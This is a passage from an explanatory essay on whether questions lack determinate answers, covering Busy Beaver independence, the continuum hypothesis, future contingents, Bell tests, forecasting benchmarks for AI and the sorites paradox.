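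The argument needs an actual machine, and the fewer states that machine has, the more Busy Beaver numbers the argument covers. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit one, with 7,910 states. Unlike the machine above, it depended on a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman, who has not published his proof that the statement is independent. Aaronson, in *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*, says the result also assumed the consistency of a system stronger than ZFC. According to Aaronson, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Yedidia also built a 4,888-state machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

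Others then made the machines much smaller. This table gives the main steps from BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*.

| States | Date | Who found it | AI help listed | Rocq file listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | none | no |
| 1,919 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | none | no |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | none | no |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | none | no |
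| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade | none | no |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | none | no |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira | ChatGPT in the search, Claude in the formal proof | yes |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer | ChatGPT in the search, GPT and Claude in the formal proof | yes |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Claude in the formal proof | yes |

The record was still 215 states in early November 2026. Some of the savings came from trimming the theory. Wade's machine leaves out ZF's axiom of regularity, because ZF is consistent if and only if the remaining axioms are. Formal checking matters because it is hard to tell by looking that a table of a few hundred rules searches through the proofs of set theory, and one wrong entry could leave a machine that has nothing to do with ZF. The Rocq files cover only the three most recent machines, and the source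 given for the 335-state machine is a chat message.

So ZF can determine BB(5) but not BB(215), and nobody knows the smallest n for which it cannot determine BB(n). (Rocq's logic is stronger than ZF, but according to the wiki, the BB(5) proof uses nothing that ZF lacks.) In his survey *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, Aaronson asked whether ZF already fails at BB(20). After the new bounds on BB(6), he wondered whether it fails at BB(7), BB(8) or BB(9).

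Stronger axioms would help determine some of these numbers. Anyone who accepts "ZF is consistent" as a new axiom can prove that the 215-state machine never halts. But any axioms that a computer could list, and that imply no false statements of arithmetic, fail to determine BB(n) from some n onwards. If a Turing machine could simulate all the reasoning human mathematicians will ever do, and none of their conclusions is false, then there is some n for which no human can ever establish BB(n). That value would be as unknowable as the number of coins in the purse, and apparently just as definite.

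### What makes "finite" definite?

That last claim relies on the idea that a machine either halts after a finite number of steps or never halts. The argument about Goldbach's conjecture relies on a similar idea, since an exception can be checked only if it is a finite number. Hartry Field asks what makes the word "finite" definite enough for these arguments.

His worry comes from unusual models. If ZF is consistent, nobody can prove its consistency from its own axioms, so we can add the axiom "ZF is inconsistent" without creating a contradiction. Gödel also proved that every consistent list of axioms of this kind has a model, so ZF has a model in which the 215-state machine halts. The machine doesn't halt after any ordinary number of steps, so the model must contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones, and the machine halts after one of those. Mathematicians call such models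 *nonstandard* and say that the extra objects are not really finite numbers. But everything we accept about finite numbers is equally true of the objects in some nonstandard model, so our use of the word "finite" doesn't seem to rule them out.

In February 1998, Charlie Silver put the Goldbach argument to Field on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list. Field (1998), in *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"*, replied that the argument is correct if "finite" has a determinate meaning. If it doesn't, some equally legitimate interpretations of "number" include extra numbers beyond the ordinary ones. No ordinary number would be an exception to an independent Goldbach conjecture, but an extra number might be. The conjecture would then be true on some interpretations and false on others, so it would not be determinately true.

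A few days later, Field (1998), in *Simpson query*, described the most extreme position of this kind, which he called View W, for "weird". It holds that every statement independent of the strongest mathematical theory we accept is indeterminate. Field applied classical logic to such statements, so if Goldbach's conjecture were independent, it would be either true or false, but not determinately either. View W also implies that the theory we accept cannot be determinately consistent. Field did not find the view attractive, but he thought it coherent, and he thought there was a strong case that we must accept it unless someone can explain what makes "finite" determinate.

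Warren and Waxman set out Field's proposal to explain "finite" by appeal to the physical universe. It uses sets of events that have an earliest and a latest member and whose members are all at least a second apart, such as some of the ticks of a clock between noon and a later moment. It assumes that time goes on without end, so that there is no limit to how many events such a set can contain, and that no two moments are infinitely many seconds apart, so that each such set is finite. A collection is then finite if its members can be matched one to one with the events in some such set. Each extra number in a nonstandard model has infinitely many numbers below it, and these cannot be matched in this way, provided that words like "event" and "second" have no deviant interpretations of their own.

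Field was writing for people who, like almost everybody, are strongly inclined to think "finite" is determinate but can't see how our use of the word could make it so. He was not trying to convince those who already believed it indeterminate. The philosopher Charles Parsons objected that nobody would accept the assumption about clock ticks unless they had already ruled out nonstandard numbers on mathematical grounds. He saw no reason why our physical concepts should be more definite than our mathematical ones, especially as physicists use advanced mathematics to develop theirs. Field sympathised with people who disliked using physics in this way, but wrote, "I don't know any other way to secure determinacy." His proposal also has the strange consequence that, if time comes to an end, it no longer explains why an independent Goldbach conjecture would be determinately true.

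Warren and Waxman argue that if mathematical statements have determinate answers, something in the world or in what mathematicians do must explain why. They reject explanations that appeal to a separate realm of numbers and sets, because they think abstract objects cannot help explain natural facts such as what our words mean. They also hold that humans cannot do anything that a Turing machine could not simulate. Our practice would then amount, at best, to a list of axioms that a computer could print out, and Gödel showed that any such list is incomplete. They conclude that even arithmetic may be partly indeterminate.

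Warren and Waxman consider several ways out. One is a rule that lets us conclude that every number has a property once we have shown it for 0, for 1, for 2 and so on through all the numbers. That rule would settle every question in arithmetic, but it requires infinitely many premises, and they doubt that anyone can follow it. Another is to strengthen induction so that it covers every set of whole numbers, including those we cannot describe. This rules out nonstandard models, but we then need to explain what makes "every set" determinate. A third is that we picture the sequence of numbers in our minds. If this means perceiving an abstract object, it brings back the separate realm, and if it doesn't, it seems to require more than a Turing machine can do. They think Field's clock is the only somewhat plausible appeal to the physical world, although they share Parsons's worry. They don't claim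 to have proved their conclusion, and they answer "Maybe" to the question of whether the argument is sound.

The doubt about "finite" is hard to confine to a few exotic statements. A proof is a finite list of statements, so if "finite" is indeterminate, so is "provable". As Field noticed, it could then be indeterminate whether a statement is independent at all. Warren and Waxman's argument also depends on "finite", because it relies on what a computer could print out and on which theories are consistent. The argument doesn't refute itself, because someone can assume a thing to show that it leads to trouble. But a person who accepts its conclusion can rely much less on its premises. It seems more certain that the 215-state machine either halts or runs for ever than that any theory of how words get their meanings is right. If so, the lack of an agreed explanation is a gap in our theories of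 meaning and a poor reason to give up the definite answer.

### The continuum hypothesis

Mathematicians say two sets have the same size if the members of one can be paired off with the members of the other. By this standard there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, since 0 pairs with 0, 1 with 2, 2 with 4, and so on. Georg Cantor showed that there are more real numbers (numbers that can be written as decimals, possibly endless ones) than whole numbers. If someone claims to have a numbered list of all the decimals between 0 and 1, we can build a new decimal that is not on it. Its first digit is 5 if the first digit of the first entry is 4, and otherwise 4. Its second digit depends in the same way on the second digit of the second entry, and so on. The new decimal differs from every entry, so the list was incomplete.

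Cantor's *continuum hypothesis* is that no infinite set of real numbers is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of all real numbers. He could not prove it, and David Hilbert put it first on his list of problems for the twentieth century. In 1938 Gödel showed that if ZFC is consistent, nobody can refute the hypothesis from it. He restricted a model of set theory to sets that can be built in stages, each from sets already there, and proved that the hypothesis is true in the restricted model. In 1963 Paul Cohen invented a way of adding new sets to a model and used it to make the hypothesis false, so nobody can prove it from ZFC either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis*, later work showed that ZFC puts hardly any limit on how large the set of real numbers is.

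The counterexample argument doesn't work for the continuum hypothesis. A counterexample would be an infinite set of real numbers, which nobody could check number by number. Proving that the set was of intermediate size would also require ruling out every possible way of pairing its members with the whole numbers or with all the real numbers. The independence of the hypothesis therefore doesn't show whether it is true, nor does it show that there is no answer, as the Rosser statement illustrates.

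Cohen and others took the independence results to show that the question of whether the continuum hypothesis is true has no answer. In their view, we can adopt axioms that make the hypothesis true or axioms that make it false, and neither choice is correct. Gödel thought the results showed only that our axioms were too weak. He proposed adding large cardinal axioms, which assert the existence of extremely large infinite sets, and expected them to settle the hypothesis. These axioms turned out to settle many other independent questions, effectively including all those of lower complexity than the continuum hypothesis, but the standard ones cannot settle the hypothesis itself.

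Solomon Feferman, a logician, saw this as a reason to doubt the question. He wrote in 2000 that the hypothesis was independent of every remotely plausible axiom anyone had considered, including all the large cardinal axioms, and asked whether it was "a definite problem" at all. Donald Martin, a set theorist, had written in 1976 that the longer nobody found an axiom that decided the hypothesis, the stronger the case would be that our concept of a set is too unclear to settle it.

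W. Hugh Woodin has looked for such an axiom, and the answer he expects has changed. He first argued against the continuum hypothesis. As Clarke-Doane summarises the argument in *What is Absolute Undecidability?*, we should want a theory that settles, in a certain strong logic, all questions at the level of sets where the hypothesis belongs, and if some unproved conjectures hold, any such theory implies that the hypothesis is false. Clarke-Doane also noted that Woodin's view might be changing, and Woodin has since worked towards an "ultimate" version of Gödel's slimmer universe that would have room for large cardinals. If every set belonged to that universe, the continuum hypothesis would be true. This programme also depends on unproved conjectures. Throughout, Woodin has treated the question as having an answer that mathematicians may find.

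Joel David Hamkins, by contrast, believes that there are many universes of sets. *More than a Decade in the Set-Theoretic Multiverse* (2025) places his view at one extreme among such theories because he treats every model of any consistent set theory as legitimate. The continuum hypothesis is true in some universes and false in others, and Hamkins regards the question as settled by what set theorists know about where it holds. But the legitimate models then include those in which the 215-state machine halts, so his view leaves arithmetic open as well, much as View W does. Other believers in many universes accept only those that Cohen's method generates from a single core. That method adds no new whole numbers, so on their view the continuum hypothesis varies between universes but arithmetic does not. The 2025 survey reports that no proposed extension of ZFC has won acceptance as the new standard.

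### Can one doubt the hypothesis and keep the ordinary axioms?

Feferman and Martin doubted that the continuum hypothesis had a definite answer, but they had no such doubts about ordinary axioms, like the axiom that every whole number has a successor. Clarke-Doane says that justifying this difference requires a sense of "absolutely undecidable" in which the continuum hypothesis is absolutely undecidable, ordinary axioms are not, and whatever is absolutely undecidable has no definite answer. He argues that no sense meets all three conditions.

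Suppose we call a statement absolutely undecidable if it is independent of all plausible axioms. People who think the continuum hypothesis has an answer will reply that some plausible axioms settle it. Keith Devlin found it plausible that all sets belong to Gödel's constructible universe, which implies the hypothesis. Matthew Foreman proposed new large cardinal axioms that also imply it. Anyone who calls the hypothesis absolutely undecidable because these axioms are implausible is assuming what they were supposed to show.

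Whether most mathematicians find an axiom plausible is a poor test of whether it should count. Most mathematicians could not list the axioms of set theory, and those who study a particular axiom closely often disagree about it. The number of people who accept an axiom also depends on accidents. If Foreman had had more graduate students, his axioms might have won a majority, but it is hard to believe that this would have made the continuum hypothesis determinate when it isn't now.

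Clarke-Doane's best proposal is that a statement is absolutely undecidable if people could disagree about it without any of them being at fault, even if they were perfect at logic, understood the concepts and paid full attention. The dispute between Devlin and Woodin seems to be like this. It is easier to see why such disagreement would matter in mathematics than in physics. Two faultless physicists might disagree about electrons, but the word "electron" is causally connected to real particles, which can still give it a definite meaning. We have no causal contact with sets, so if our concept of a set doesn't settle a question, it is hard to see what else could.

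But able mathematicians have also rejected ordinary axioms. Michael Potter has challenged the axiom of choice, and Hermann Weyl called a basic axiom of calculus false. Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, rejected induction, though he understood arithmetic and knew that hardly anyone agreed with him. If Nelson merely meant something different by "number", then Woodin and Foreman might merely mean different things by "set". Calling Nelson's objection philosophical doesn't set it apart either, because Woodin's case against the continuum hypothesis also relied on a philosophical view about what sets are. Clarke-Doane even thinks the dispute over the continuum hypothesis is more likely to end than those over induction and choice. Mathematicians might disprove the conjecture on which Woodin's case relied or find a contradiction in Foreman's axioms, but they already seem to have most of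 the theorems that bear on the other two disputes.

He concludes that anyone who infers indeterminacy from absolute undecidability has two options. She can hold that every mathematical statement has a determinate answer, and accept that faultless thinkers could be wrong about almost all of mathematics, or she can hold that hardly any interesting mathematical statement has a determinate answer.

Clarke-Doane's argument is strong against anyone who singles out the continuum hypothesis because people cannot agree about it or decide it. But there is another reason to single it out. Field thought in 1998 that nothing in how we use "set" rules out models that give the set of real numbers different sizes, and concluded that its size was indeterminate. He was reluctant to say the same about arithmetic, because he thought clock ticks might make "finite" determinate. Warren and Waxman agree that even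 if one of the ways of rescuing arithmetic from indeterminacy succeeds, none of them obviously extends to sets. Nelson's doubts about induction don't affect this contrast, because they leave it just as definite whether a particular machine halts. We can at least say what halting would be for the 215-state machine, namely stopping after some tick of the clock. Nobody has described anything comparable that would make one answer about the continuum hypothesis right, apart from the universe of sets itself.

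## Does a question about the future already have an answer?

We may never settle the continuum hypothesis, but we can find out how a coin will land tomorrow by waiting. Yet many philosophers have thought that the question about the coin has no answer today. Suppose Ann says today that the coin will land heads, and tomorrow it does. Most people would then say she was right. It is harder to say whether she was already right when she spoke, and the main views about this began as replies to an argument in Aristotle.

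### The sea battle

In chapter 9 of *De Interpretatione*, Aristotle considers a sea battle that may or may not take place tomorrow. Philosophers call a statement about an event that could still happen or not happen a *future contingent*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* gives two arguments, combined below.

1. Either there will be a sea battle tomorrow or there will not.
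2. If there will be one, "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is true today. If there will not, it is false today.
3. So the statement is either true today or false today.
4. If it is true today, the battle is inevitable. If it is false today, the battle is impossible.
5. So the battle is either inevitable or impossible.

"Inevitable" here means that the past and the present make it impossible for the battle not to happen. The same reasoning applies to every event, and Aristotle objects that nobody would then have any reason to deliberate or take trouble over anything. On the usual reading, he accepts lines 1 and 4 and rejects line 3. He doesn't discuss line 2, which leads from line 1 to line 3. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to reject line 1, 2 or 4. Someone who thinks that the past and the laws of nature already fix everything can accept the conclusion.

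### Five replies

One reply is that the statement is already true or false, and we don't know which. The medieval philosopher William of Ockham took this view to explain how God could know the future without making everything inevitable. He rejected line 4. Suppose there will be a battle. Then the statement is true today because of what the admirals will do tomorrow, and they could still call the battle off. If they were going to call it off, the statement would be false today. So it is true but not determinately true, because it is false on some courses of events that are still possible.

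MacFarlane, in *Future Contingents and Relative Truth*, objects that this view gives up the open future it was supposed to protect. He pictures possible futures as branches from the present, with a "thin red line" marking the one that will happen. If there is such a line, he thinks, the other branches are possible only in the sense that we can't rule them out. A follower of Ockham can answer that things that don't happen may still be possible. Casimir III, for example, had no son to succeed him but could have had one.

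The objection has a second part, which is harder to answer. If the present moment belongs to several branches, nothing about it makes one of them *the* future. David Lewis accepted this and concluded that futures don't branch. On his view, other worlds are exactly like ours up to now and then diverge. We live in only one world, and we don't know what will happen because we can't tell which world it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a complaint about this view with Betty, who will spend her life selling cosmetics and wonders whether she could become a famous photographer. On Lewis's view she could, because a woman very like her in another world becomes one. The complaint is that Betty was asking about herself, not about that other woman. Lewis's defenders reply that the existence of such a woman is what makes this possible for Betty.

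Łukasiewicz rejected line 1. He gave future contingents a third value, "indeterminate", and drew up tables for calculating the value of a complex statement from the values of its parts. If a statement is indeterminate, so is its denial, and if both halves of an "or" statement are indeterminate, so is the whole. "Either there will be a sea battle tomorrow or there will not" is therefore indeterminate.

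The logician Richmond Thomason kept line 1 and gave up line 2. He counted a statement about the future as true if it holds on every course of events still open, and false if it holds on none. This is the supervaluationist idea with possible futures in place of interpretations of words. Every open course has either a battle or no battle, so line 1 is true. But "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is not true today, even if a battle does happen, because it fails on other open courses.

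Another view is that "will" means something like "must". Then "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is false today if the battle can still fail to happen. Todd, in *Defending The Open Future*, holds that all future contingents are false for this kind of reason. The statement then has a truth value, as line 3 requires. But the second half of line 4 fails, because the statement can be false while the battle is still possible. Line 1 depends on what "will not" means. If it means "cannot", both halves are false, and so is line 1. If it means only "is not bound to", line 1 is true. According to *On Jan Łukasiewicz’s many-valued logic and his criticism of determinism*, Łukasiewicz took "will" in the "must" sense, which would explain why he thought a true statement about the future made the event unavoidable.

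MacFarlane thinks the argument tacitly assumes that whether a statement made at a particular time is true doesn't depend on who is asking or when. On his view, it can depend on when someone assesses the statement. Someone assessing it today has to consider every open branch, so it is neither true nor false, as Thomason says, and line 2 fails. A sailor in the middle of the battle tomorrow has to consider only the branches that lead to that moment. She can correctly say that yesterday's statement was true, although the battle wasn't inevitable yesterday, so for her line 4 fails.

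### Was Ann right?

This is how the five views treat Ann's guess, if nothing today determines how the coin will land.

| View | "It will land heads", today | "It will land heads or it will not", today | After heads, was Ann right when she spoke? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled future | True or false, but nobody knows which | True | Yes |
| Łukasiewicz | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | No, though she wasn't wrong |
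| Thomason | Neither true nor false | True | No, though she wasn't wrong |
| "Will" means "must" | False | False, or true if "will not" means "is not bound to" | No, she was wrong |
| MacFarlane | Neither true nor false | True | Yes, for someone asking after the toss |

Łukasiewicz's entry in the third column looks wrong, and adding more truth values wouldn't help. Suppose Ben will toss a second coin. "Ann's coin will land heads or Ann's coin will not" is certain, but "Ann's coin will land heads or Ben's coin will not" could turn out false, if hers lands tails and his lands heads. Both sentences have the form "p or not-q", and all their parts are indeterminate, so any table that uses only the values of the parts must give both sentences the same value.

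Thomason avoids this but has trouble with the last column. If Ann has bet on heads, she hopes that her statement is true, not that heads is inevitable, which she may be sure it isn't. When the coin lands heads, her friends will say "You were right!", but on Thomason's view her statement wasn't true when she made it. The "must" view does worse, since it implies that someone who said "heads" and someone who said "tails" were both wrong. Todd concedes that people constantly assert future contingents, but argues that his view gives them little reason to stop.

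The idea behind "You were right!" is that if it rains today, yesterday's "It will rain tomorrow" was true. Deflorio and Frigerio (2023) discuss this idea under the name "retro-closure" and report that Todd and Rabern have argued against combining it with an open future. Suppose a coin will be tossed tomorrow, and tonight an angel lists everything that is true today. If the future is open, "The coin will land heads" is not on her list. But if the coin does land heads, retro-closure implies that the sentence was true today, so she missed a truth that, on the open view, did not exist when she made the list.

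MacFarlane can say that the list is complete as assessed tonight and incomplete as assessed tomorrow. Gareth Evans had argued, against an earlier view of this kind, that such relativity can't make sense of assertion, because it is unclear what Ann should aim at if what she says is correct at some times and not at others. MacFarlane compares assertion to a game of rock, paper, scissors with several players, in which the same move can beat one opponent and lose to another. He suggests that people who assert something commit themselves to giving reasons for it if challenged, and to withdrawing it if they can't. Someone who proves today that the toss is pure chance can make Ann withdraw her statement. After the toss, she can answer the same challenge by pointing to the coin. *MacFarlane on Relative Truth* offers a simpler alternative, on which what she said was not true then but is true now.

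The words "You were right!" are evidence against Łukasiewicz, Thomason and the "must" view. They aren't evidence for Ockham over MacFarlane or the reverse, because the two agree about the coin after the toss and disagree only about its status beforehand. Lewis thought that if futures branch, our talk about the future is deeply confused. MacFarlane replies in a later paper that we can make sense of this talk whether or not futures branch. If he is right, we can't learn whether the future is open from the way people talk about bets and predictions.

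### Why chance is not enough

Physics may not settle whether a question about the future already has an answer, even if it shows that the future is undetermined. Suppose a quantum measurement decides a coin toss, and the laws of nature give only a probability of one half for each outcome. The future is then undetermined, meaning that the complete state of the world today, together with the laws, is compatible with both heads and tails.

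But the state of the world two days ago didn't fix how yesterday's coin toss would land either, and that question has an answer. So there can be a fact about an event that nothing earlier fixed. To conclude that tomorrow's toss has no answer yet, we also have to assume that there is a fact about it today only if something that exists today makes one answer right. That is a claim about time, and the discovery of chance in physics doesn't establish it.

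The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the views that no future exists, that many equally real futures exist, and that one future exists. All three are compatible with chance. On the last two views, each future can be complete in every detail even though the present doesn't determine which one comes next. Some philosophers think that even a version of the first view, on which the past and present exist but the future doesn't, allows every statement about tomorrow to be true or false.

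The claim that there is no answer yet is also hard to explain. MacFarlane asks what it means to say that there is no fact of the matter about which future is the actual one. When we say this about a vague word like "heap", he takes us to be expressing practical indecision about where to draw the line. That doesn't help with the coin, because nobody thinks it is up to us to decide which futures are candidates. Barnes and Williams, who treat indeterminacy in the world as basic, could say that "It will land heads" is either true or false, but that it is indeterminate which.

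If a future coin toss depends on pure chance, nobody could work out the result today from facts about the present, however many they knew. This is true whether or not there is already an answer.

### Answers that particles might carry

Physicists asked a similar question about quantum measurements that give one of two results, apparently by chance. Did the particle already carry the result before it was measured? The dispute about these hidden results looked much like Lorentz and Einstein's disagreement about absolute simultaneity, in which no experiment could favour either side. In 1964 John Bell found a way to test one important version of the dispute about hidden results.

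The usual test, named CHSH after its four inventors, uses two boxes too far apart to exchange signals during a trial. In each trial, each box receives a random input, 0 or 1, and produces an output, +1 or −1. Experimenters multiply the two outputs, which gives +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. They average these products separately for each of the four pairs of inputs, add the averages for (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), and subtract the average for (1,1). The result is called S.

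Suppose the outputs already exist before anybody asks for them.

1. Box A holds an answer A₀ for input 0 and an answer A₁ for input 1. Box B holds B₀ and B₁. Each is +1 or −1, and none depends on the other box's input.
2. For any one trial, consider A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁. This equals A₀(B₀ + B₁) + A₁(B₀ − B₁).
3. B₀ and B₁ are either the same or opposite. If they are the same, the second bracket is 0 and the first is +2 or −2. If they are opposite, it is the other way round. Either way, the whole expression is +2 or −2.
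4. So its average over many trials cannot be more than 2.
5. Nobody can observe all four products in one trial, because each box gets only one input. But the inputs are random and have no connection with the stored answers, so the trials with a given pair of inputs are a fair sample of all the trials. S therefore cannot exceed 2, except by luck.

No set of stored answers can make the boxes agree for three pairs of inputs and differ for the fourth. At best, the boxes get three of the four pairs right, or 75 per cent.

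Quantum theory predicts a higher score for pairs of electrons in a certain entangled state, in which the results of measurements on the two are linked. An electron's spin gives one of two results when measured along a chosen direction. If the directions for the two electrons are at an angle θ, the average product of the results is −cos θ. The experimenter can set the directions 135 degrees apart for the first three pairs of inputs and 45 degrees apart for the fourth. The average is then about 0.71 for each of the first three and −0.71 for the fourth, so S is 2√2, or about 2.83. The boxes would do what we want in about 85 per cent of trials.

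Early experiments exceeded 2, but they had loopholes. In some, the boxes were close enough for a signal to pass between them. In others, the detectors missed many particles, and the ones they detected might not have been typical. Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, closed both loopholes at once. They put single electrons in diamond chips in two laboratories 1,280 metres apart at Delft University of Technology. A third laboratory between them detected light from both electrons and signalled when they were entangled, so the team could count every such trial. Light takes 4.27 microseconds to travel between the two laboratories. The machines chose the inputs at random and finished reading the electrons within that time, with 90 billionths of a second to spare.

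The team ran 245 trials in 220 hours and found S = 2.42 ± 0.20, or success in about 80 per cent of trials. If the boxes had used stored answers, even ones they could adjust after each trial based on earlier results, the probability of a score at least this high would have been at most 3.9 per cent. That is fairly weak evidence on its own. But the Delft team repeated the test, and *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016) records that two other groups exceeded a related limit with particles of light within three months of the first run. *Loophole-Free Bell Tests and the Falsification of Local Realism* (2018) counts these experiments as closing the significant loopholes that an experiment can avoid. Something in the distant past could still have arranged the random inputs to suit the stored answers, for example, though few physicists find that plausible.

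The experiments rule out stored answers that obey step 1, including its condition that one box's answers do not depend on the other's input. They do not rule out every kind of hidden answer. In the theory David Bohm published in 1952, every particle always has an exact position, and a wave guides its motion. The particles' starting positions and the settings of the apparatus determine the result of each measurement. But the motion of one electron in an entangled pair depends instantly on what somebody does to the other, however far away it is. Box A's answer can therefore change with box B's input, so the derivation fails at step 1. Bohm's theory predicts the same 2√2 as ordinary quantum theory, so no test of this kind can tell the two theories apart.

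In Bohm's theory, nobody can know the particles' positions precisely enough to predict a result or to use the faster-than-light link between them to send a message. So if Bohm was right, tomorrow's quantum coin toss already has an answer that nobody can find out. If there are no such hidden positions, the present state of the world doesn't contain an answer. Someone who says tomorrow's result is merely unknown must accept either faster-than-light influences or, like Ockham, a truth about the future that nothing in the present determines.

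### Forecasting questions

Developers use questions about the future to test AI systems, partly because no system can have memorised the answers. Once the date has passed, somebody *resolves* the question by recording its answer as yes or no. If that is impossible, they can *annul* it, or declare it void.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used language models that could search the web to write 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025, such as whether Bulgaria would have at least eight new F-16 fighters by the end of the year. Models then forecast the outcomes as probabilities. In January 2026, two models, one of which had also made forecasts, searched the web for what had happened. They answered yes to 436 questions and no to 1,058, and annulled the other five.

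The researchers scored forecasts with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and a forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.134, OpenAI's GPT-5 0.149 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179. Somebody who always forecast 29 per cent, the share of yes answers, would have scored about 0.207. That share seems to leave out the annulled questions, so forecasts on them probably didn't affect a model's score.

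Bosse and colleagues say that the ideal label for a forecast is a probability, and that the actual outcome is only a single sample from it. This suggests that the right answer before the event is something like "70 per cent". A follower of Ockham would say that the right answer was yes or no all along, and that 70 per cent was the best forecast anyone could make. Both can still use the same scores, since the recorded outcome is the same on either view.

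Some of the questions could not be settled just by waiting for a date. An expert carefully checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found that three should have been annulled. For one, a US government shutdown had stopped the data from being collected, and for the other two, the sources named in the question did not publish the figures. The automatic system annulled only one of the three and answered the other two yes or no. If the same proportion holds for all 1,499 questions, the system should have annulled about 45 rather than five, though with such a small sample the true number could be below 20 or above 100. All five annulments came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers used to break ties. The three copies of Gemini that resolved most of the questions would have annulled none.

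In all three cases the evidence was missing. The quantity the agency would have measured during the shutdown presumably still had a value, just as the purse held some number of coins. A question can also be impossible to resolve because its wording is vague, for example if it asks whether a "major" strike will take place and the strike is a borderline case. An annulment alone doesn't show whether the evidence was missing or the wording was vague.

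Conditional questions can also lack an answer when their condition is never met. Bosse and colleagues leave conditional questions largely to future work, but one of their examples is whether at least three US states would pay to keep national parks open if the federal government shut down. If the condition is never met, the usual practice is to annul the question. Suppose Ann says that if someone tosses this coin tomorrow, it will land heads, and then nobody tosses it. Even a single settled future doesn't determine whether she was right, because that future contains no toss. If the toss would have depended on pure chance, the laws of nature give heads a probability of one half but don't determine a result.

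The derivation of the limit on S relied on answers of this kind. Each box received one input per trial, and step 1 assumed that the box also held an answer to the input it did not receive. The experiments show that we cannot always assume this, at least if nothing travels faster than light. Conditional questions about policy are different, because a governor may already have firm plans for a shutdown that never comes, and those plans could make one answer right.

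## Does a borderline case have a hidden right answer?

If nobody tosses a coin, we don't know how it would have landed because the toss never took place. But in a borderline case, nothing relevant seems to be missing. We could count every hair on Alfred's head and still not know whether to call him bald. Some philosophers think there is still a right answer, but that we can't find it. Their argument begins with an ancient puzzle.

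### The heap

Historians usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), named after the Greek word for a heap, gives it in this form.

1. One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
2. If one grain does not make a heap, two grains do not.
3. If two grains do not make a heap, three grains do not.
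4. The same goes for every further grain, up to: if 999,999 grains do not make a heap, a million grains do not.
5. So a million grains do not make a heap.

Line 1 is true and line 5 is false, yet each "if" statement seems true. The argument also works backwards. A million grains make a heap, and taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, so a single grain makes a heap. We can make the same argument with "bald", "tall", "rich" or any other word when a series of tiny steps leads from something the word clearly describes to something it clearly doesn't.

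In ordinary logic, if line 1 is true and line 5 is false, at least one of the "if" statements is false. That means some number of grains is not a heap, but adding one more grain makes it one. Most people find this incredible and want to reject the argument without accepting that a single grain can make the difference. The main theories of vagueness differ on whether that is possible.

### A boundary that nobody can find

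Timothy Williamson accepts the boundary. He is the best-known *epistemicist*, a philosopher who holds that vagueness is ignorance. He argues against the alternative, that a borderline statement is neither true nor false, roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that "Alfred is bald" is neither true nor false.
2. "Alfred is bald" is true if and only if Alfred is bald.
3. "Alfred is bald" is false if and only if Alfred is not bald.
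4. By line 1, the sentence is not true. So, by line 2, Alfred is not bald.
5. By line 1, the sentence is not false. So, by line 3, it is not the case that Alfred is not bald.
6. Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other, so line 1 must be wrong.

Lines 2 and 3 seem only to spell out what "true" and "false" mean. Dorr, who doesn't believe in hidden boundaries, finds this argument completely convincing. In *On the Possibility of Indeterminacy*, Barnett applies similar reasoning to the claim that it is metaphysically unsettled whether a man is bald. He adds the premise that a statement is true only if something settles it, and derives the same contradiction.

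If excluded middle holds too, every man is either bald or not, so "he is bald" is either true or false of each man. In a line of otherwise identical men with 0, 1, 2, 3 hairs and so on up to 100,000, the first man is bald and the last is not. So somewhere in the line, a bald man stands next to a man who has just one more hair and is not bald.

Williamson also has to explain why nobody can find this place, and he relies on the idea that knowledge needs a margin for error. If a crowd has exactly 5,000 people and 4,999 would have looked the same to us, our judgement by eye that it has at least 5,000 is correct only by luck, so we don't know it. The corresponding principle for baldness is that if we know a man with a certain number of hairs is bald, a man with one more hair is bald too.

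If someone knew where the boundary was, she would know, for example, that a man with 20,000 hairs is bald and that a man with 20,001 is not. Because she knows that the man with 20,000 hairs is bald, the margin principle implies that the man with 20,001 is bald too. But she also knows that he isn't, and nobody can know something false. The same argument works for any number, so nobody can know where the boundary is.

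The margin principle resembles the steps of the heap argument, but we can't use it to reach an absurd conclusion. It implies that if we *know* a man is bald, then a man with one more hair is bald. To apply it again, we would have to know that the second man is bald, and near the boundary we don't. The steps of the heap argument may be so tempting because one more hair never turns a man we know to be bald into one who isn't.

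### Can use fix one hair as the limit?

The most common objection is that nothing could have put the boundary at one particular hair. Nobody ever chose a number, and ordinary speakers don't count hairs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson answers that the boundary depends on all the ways speakers are disposed to use the word. We can't survey all these dispositions, and we don't know how they determine a boundary.

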